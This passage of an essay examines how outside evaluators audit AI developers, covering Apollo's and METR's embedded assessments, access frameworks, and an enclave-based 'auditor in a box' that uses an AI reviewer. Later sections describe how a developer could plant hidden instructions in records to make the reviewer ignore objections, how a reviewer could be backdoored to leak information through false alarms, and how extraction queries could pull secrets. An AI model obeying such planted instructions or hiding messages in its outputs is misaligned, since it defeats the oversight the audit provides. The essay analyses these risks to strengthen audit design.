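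Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency".

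Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This restriction would make it much harder to find out whether managers overruled the safety staff, because the best evidence may be an engineer's account of a meeting that nobody wrote down.

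### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has already completed one investigation of this kind, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

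METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
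| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

An MPC protocol could have calculated any of these numbers from hidden scores. But changing only the method changes the answer from "hardly any acceleration" to "almost three times as fast", so somebody had to judge which calculation to believe. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure that no formula produces.

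Readers can't check the judgement very far, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different number from the same evidence.

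An evaluator who has seen the redacted text can at least assess the redactions. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR considered how much the company had removed and whether its public reasons were good. This helps prevent a company from hiding embarrassing facts, but the reader still has to trust METR.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. A team working inside the company can read everything and still publish nothing that a sceptic could test. Secure computation answers only a narrow question, but anyone can check the arithmetic if the protocol is publicly auditable, and next year's auditor can ask exactly the same question again. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable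 tests matter as well as access.

It would help if evaluators always stated how much they had seen. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outsiders often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. It proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and get little information about it. The middle level gives them substantial information and some access to the model's internals, and the highest gives them comprehensive information and full access to the internals. AVERI's framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead grades the audit as a whole. Its four levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

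Both scales would make vague legal language more precise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and a company that does this could pick a lenient one. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation, either when the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. These powers are strong for examining a model but less suited to the informal questioning that an evaluator working in the company's offices can do every day.

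Insiders also learn far more than they need to answer any one question, which makes them a target. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers. An enclave that releases one number holds much less worth stealing after it shuts down.

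The two approaches therefore suit different stages of an audit. People should look for the questions, because they can follow up on unexpected findings. Once they have found a good question, they can use secure computation to answer it repeatedly without giving anyone unrestricted access inside the company.

### An AI reviewer in an enclave

Many good questions still involve reading. An AI model can read messages and reports, and an enclave can limit what leaves afterwards. A design called "auditor in a box" combines the two. It uses a language model with public weights, so that both sides can examine the reviewer. An audit works like this:

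1. The auditor and the developer write a plan that lists the data, the steps and the output. Each step is either ordinary code or an instruction to the model. Both sides sign the plan.
2. They verify the enclave in the usual way and send in their encrypted data.
3. The enclave carries out the plan and releases only the agreed output.
4. If the model flags a problem, the developer can appeal.
5. A human auditor returns from time to time to check the arrangement and look for new questions.

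For the question about safety staff, every discussion of a release could be fed to the model. For each one, the model would output whether a member of the safety team objected and whether the release went ahead without a proper reply. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as an objection and a proper reply, and could first test their wording on invented discussions.

Ordinary code enforces the limit on the output, so the limit holds however badly the model behaves. If the enclave releases one yes-or-no answer a week, only 52 bits leave in a year, which is less than seven characters of text.

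Such a short answer is useful only if the model makes few mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 discussions, and managers overruled the safety staff in 20 of them. A model that flags 90% of the real cases and 2% of the others will flag 18 real cases and about 200 others. If the enclave outputs "yes" whenever the model flags anything, it will output "yes" for almost every large developer, including those whose managers never overruled the safety staff.

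The appeal is meant to remove these false alarms. The developer has a limited time to submit missing context, or to propose a further question whose answer would clear the developer, and the model reviews the submission inside the enclave. This assumes that if a flag is wrong, evidence exists to show it. The assumption is more convincing for documents than for conversations, because the developer has nothing to submit if a manager answered the objection over lunch.

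A dishonest developer could also keep resubmitting slightly different evidence until the model accepts it. The design therefore includes a public log of successful and failed appeals. The log should show occasional corrections for an honest developer and many rejections for one looking for a loophole.

The software runs example plans in a real enclave, but it is still a basic prototype.

### Testing whether the reviewer keeps secrets

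Longer answers are more useful to an auditor, but the model may repeat something confidential in them. The enclave can't prevent this, because the answer is supposed to leave it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that tries to stop such leaks in two ways.

First, the model is trained not to reveal secrets even when an algorithm alters its internal numbers in whatever way makes a leak most likely. Second, another model checks every answer and rewrites any that seem to reveal a secret. If the check is inconclusive, the system treats the answer as a leak.

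Duddu and He tested three small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding categories shared by several private collections, and answering questions from a private database. They also attacked the models with questions designed to extract names, places, dates and contact details.

They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's answer that is correct) with recall *R* (the share of the correct answer that the model gave):

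F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the correct answer is "ninth century" and the model writes "ninth century AD", then *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Task | F1, unprotected | F1, protected | Answers that leaked under attack, unprotected | Answers that leaked under attack, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
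| Categories in common | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Questions from a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

The protection worked well and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. But if each hostile question has an independent 4% chance of extracting a secret, a hundred of them have a 98% chance of extracting at least one. The auditor and developer should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit their number, as in the auditor-in-a-box design.

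The true leak rates are also higher if the attacks extracted secrets that the test didn't count. Duddu and He used software to mark the sensitive words, and counted a leak only if an answer revealed one of them. Names and telephone numbers are easy to recognise, but the software would miss an idea for training a model, which has no standard form and may be a developer's most valuable secret. The same model, Qwen3-8B, both checked the answers for indirect leaks and later judged whether any had got through, so it could miss the same disguised leak twice.

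Speed is less of a problem. On one H100 chip, a model answered a question about a document in 2 to 3 seconds, the check took 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds. Reviewing 10,000 short discussions at about 11 seconds each would take about 31 hours, plus the time for any rewrites.

Searching a large archive is harder. If the model opened only the relevant records, the machine's operator could see which ones and guess what the auditor was looking for. Duddu and He therefore make the model read every record in a fixed order. This cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But they consider the method impractical for more than about 100,000 records, and a large developer's staff could write that many messages in a day.

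### Whether to trust the reviewing model

Unlike an arithmetic protocol, which gives the right answer if it follows its rules, a language model can follow every instruction in the plan and still misinterpret a message. The enclave can prove which model processed the records, but not that the model interpreted them correctly. The F1 scores come from small models and don't translate directly into error rates for yes-or-no questions, but they are a reason not to treat a verdict as proof. Before an audit, the two sides should measure the model's mistakes on realistic examples that people have already judged.

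The developer also supplies the material that the model reads, and could hide instructions in it, such as a sentence in an old message telling the model to ignore every objection. Because the model's weights are public, the developer can test wordings on its own copy until one works. The plan can include a second model to detect such instructions, but the developer can practise against that one too.

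A secret reviewer would be harder to fool, but the developer would have to trust whoever made it, because even a one-bit answer can carry a hidden message. For example, the auditor could train the reviewer to raise a false alarm whenever the developer uses a particular training technique. The developer would win its appeal, but the auditor would have learned that it uses the technique.

One remedy is to use five models from five organisations in different countries and release only the majority's answer. Three of the organisations would then have to collude to send a hidden message. This is the corruption threshold from MPC, with model makers in place of server operators. A majority vote doesn't prevent unintended errors if all five models misread the same sentence, which is quite likely if they were trained on similar text. The most capable models also belong to the companies under audit,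 so an independent panel may have to use weaker ones.

For these reasons, a flag from an AI reviewer should lead to a human investigation, not directly to a penalty. A "no" needs checking too. The returning auditor can read a random sample of the discussions that the model did not flag, under the same confidentiality terms as METR's staff, to see whether it missed anything. The auditor also has to check that the enclave still receives all the relevant records. If the staff have moved their arguments about releases to a different chat program since the last visit, the enclave will keep returning "no".
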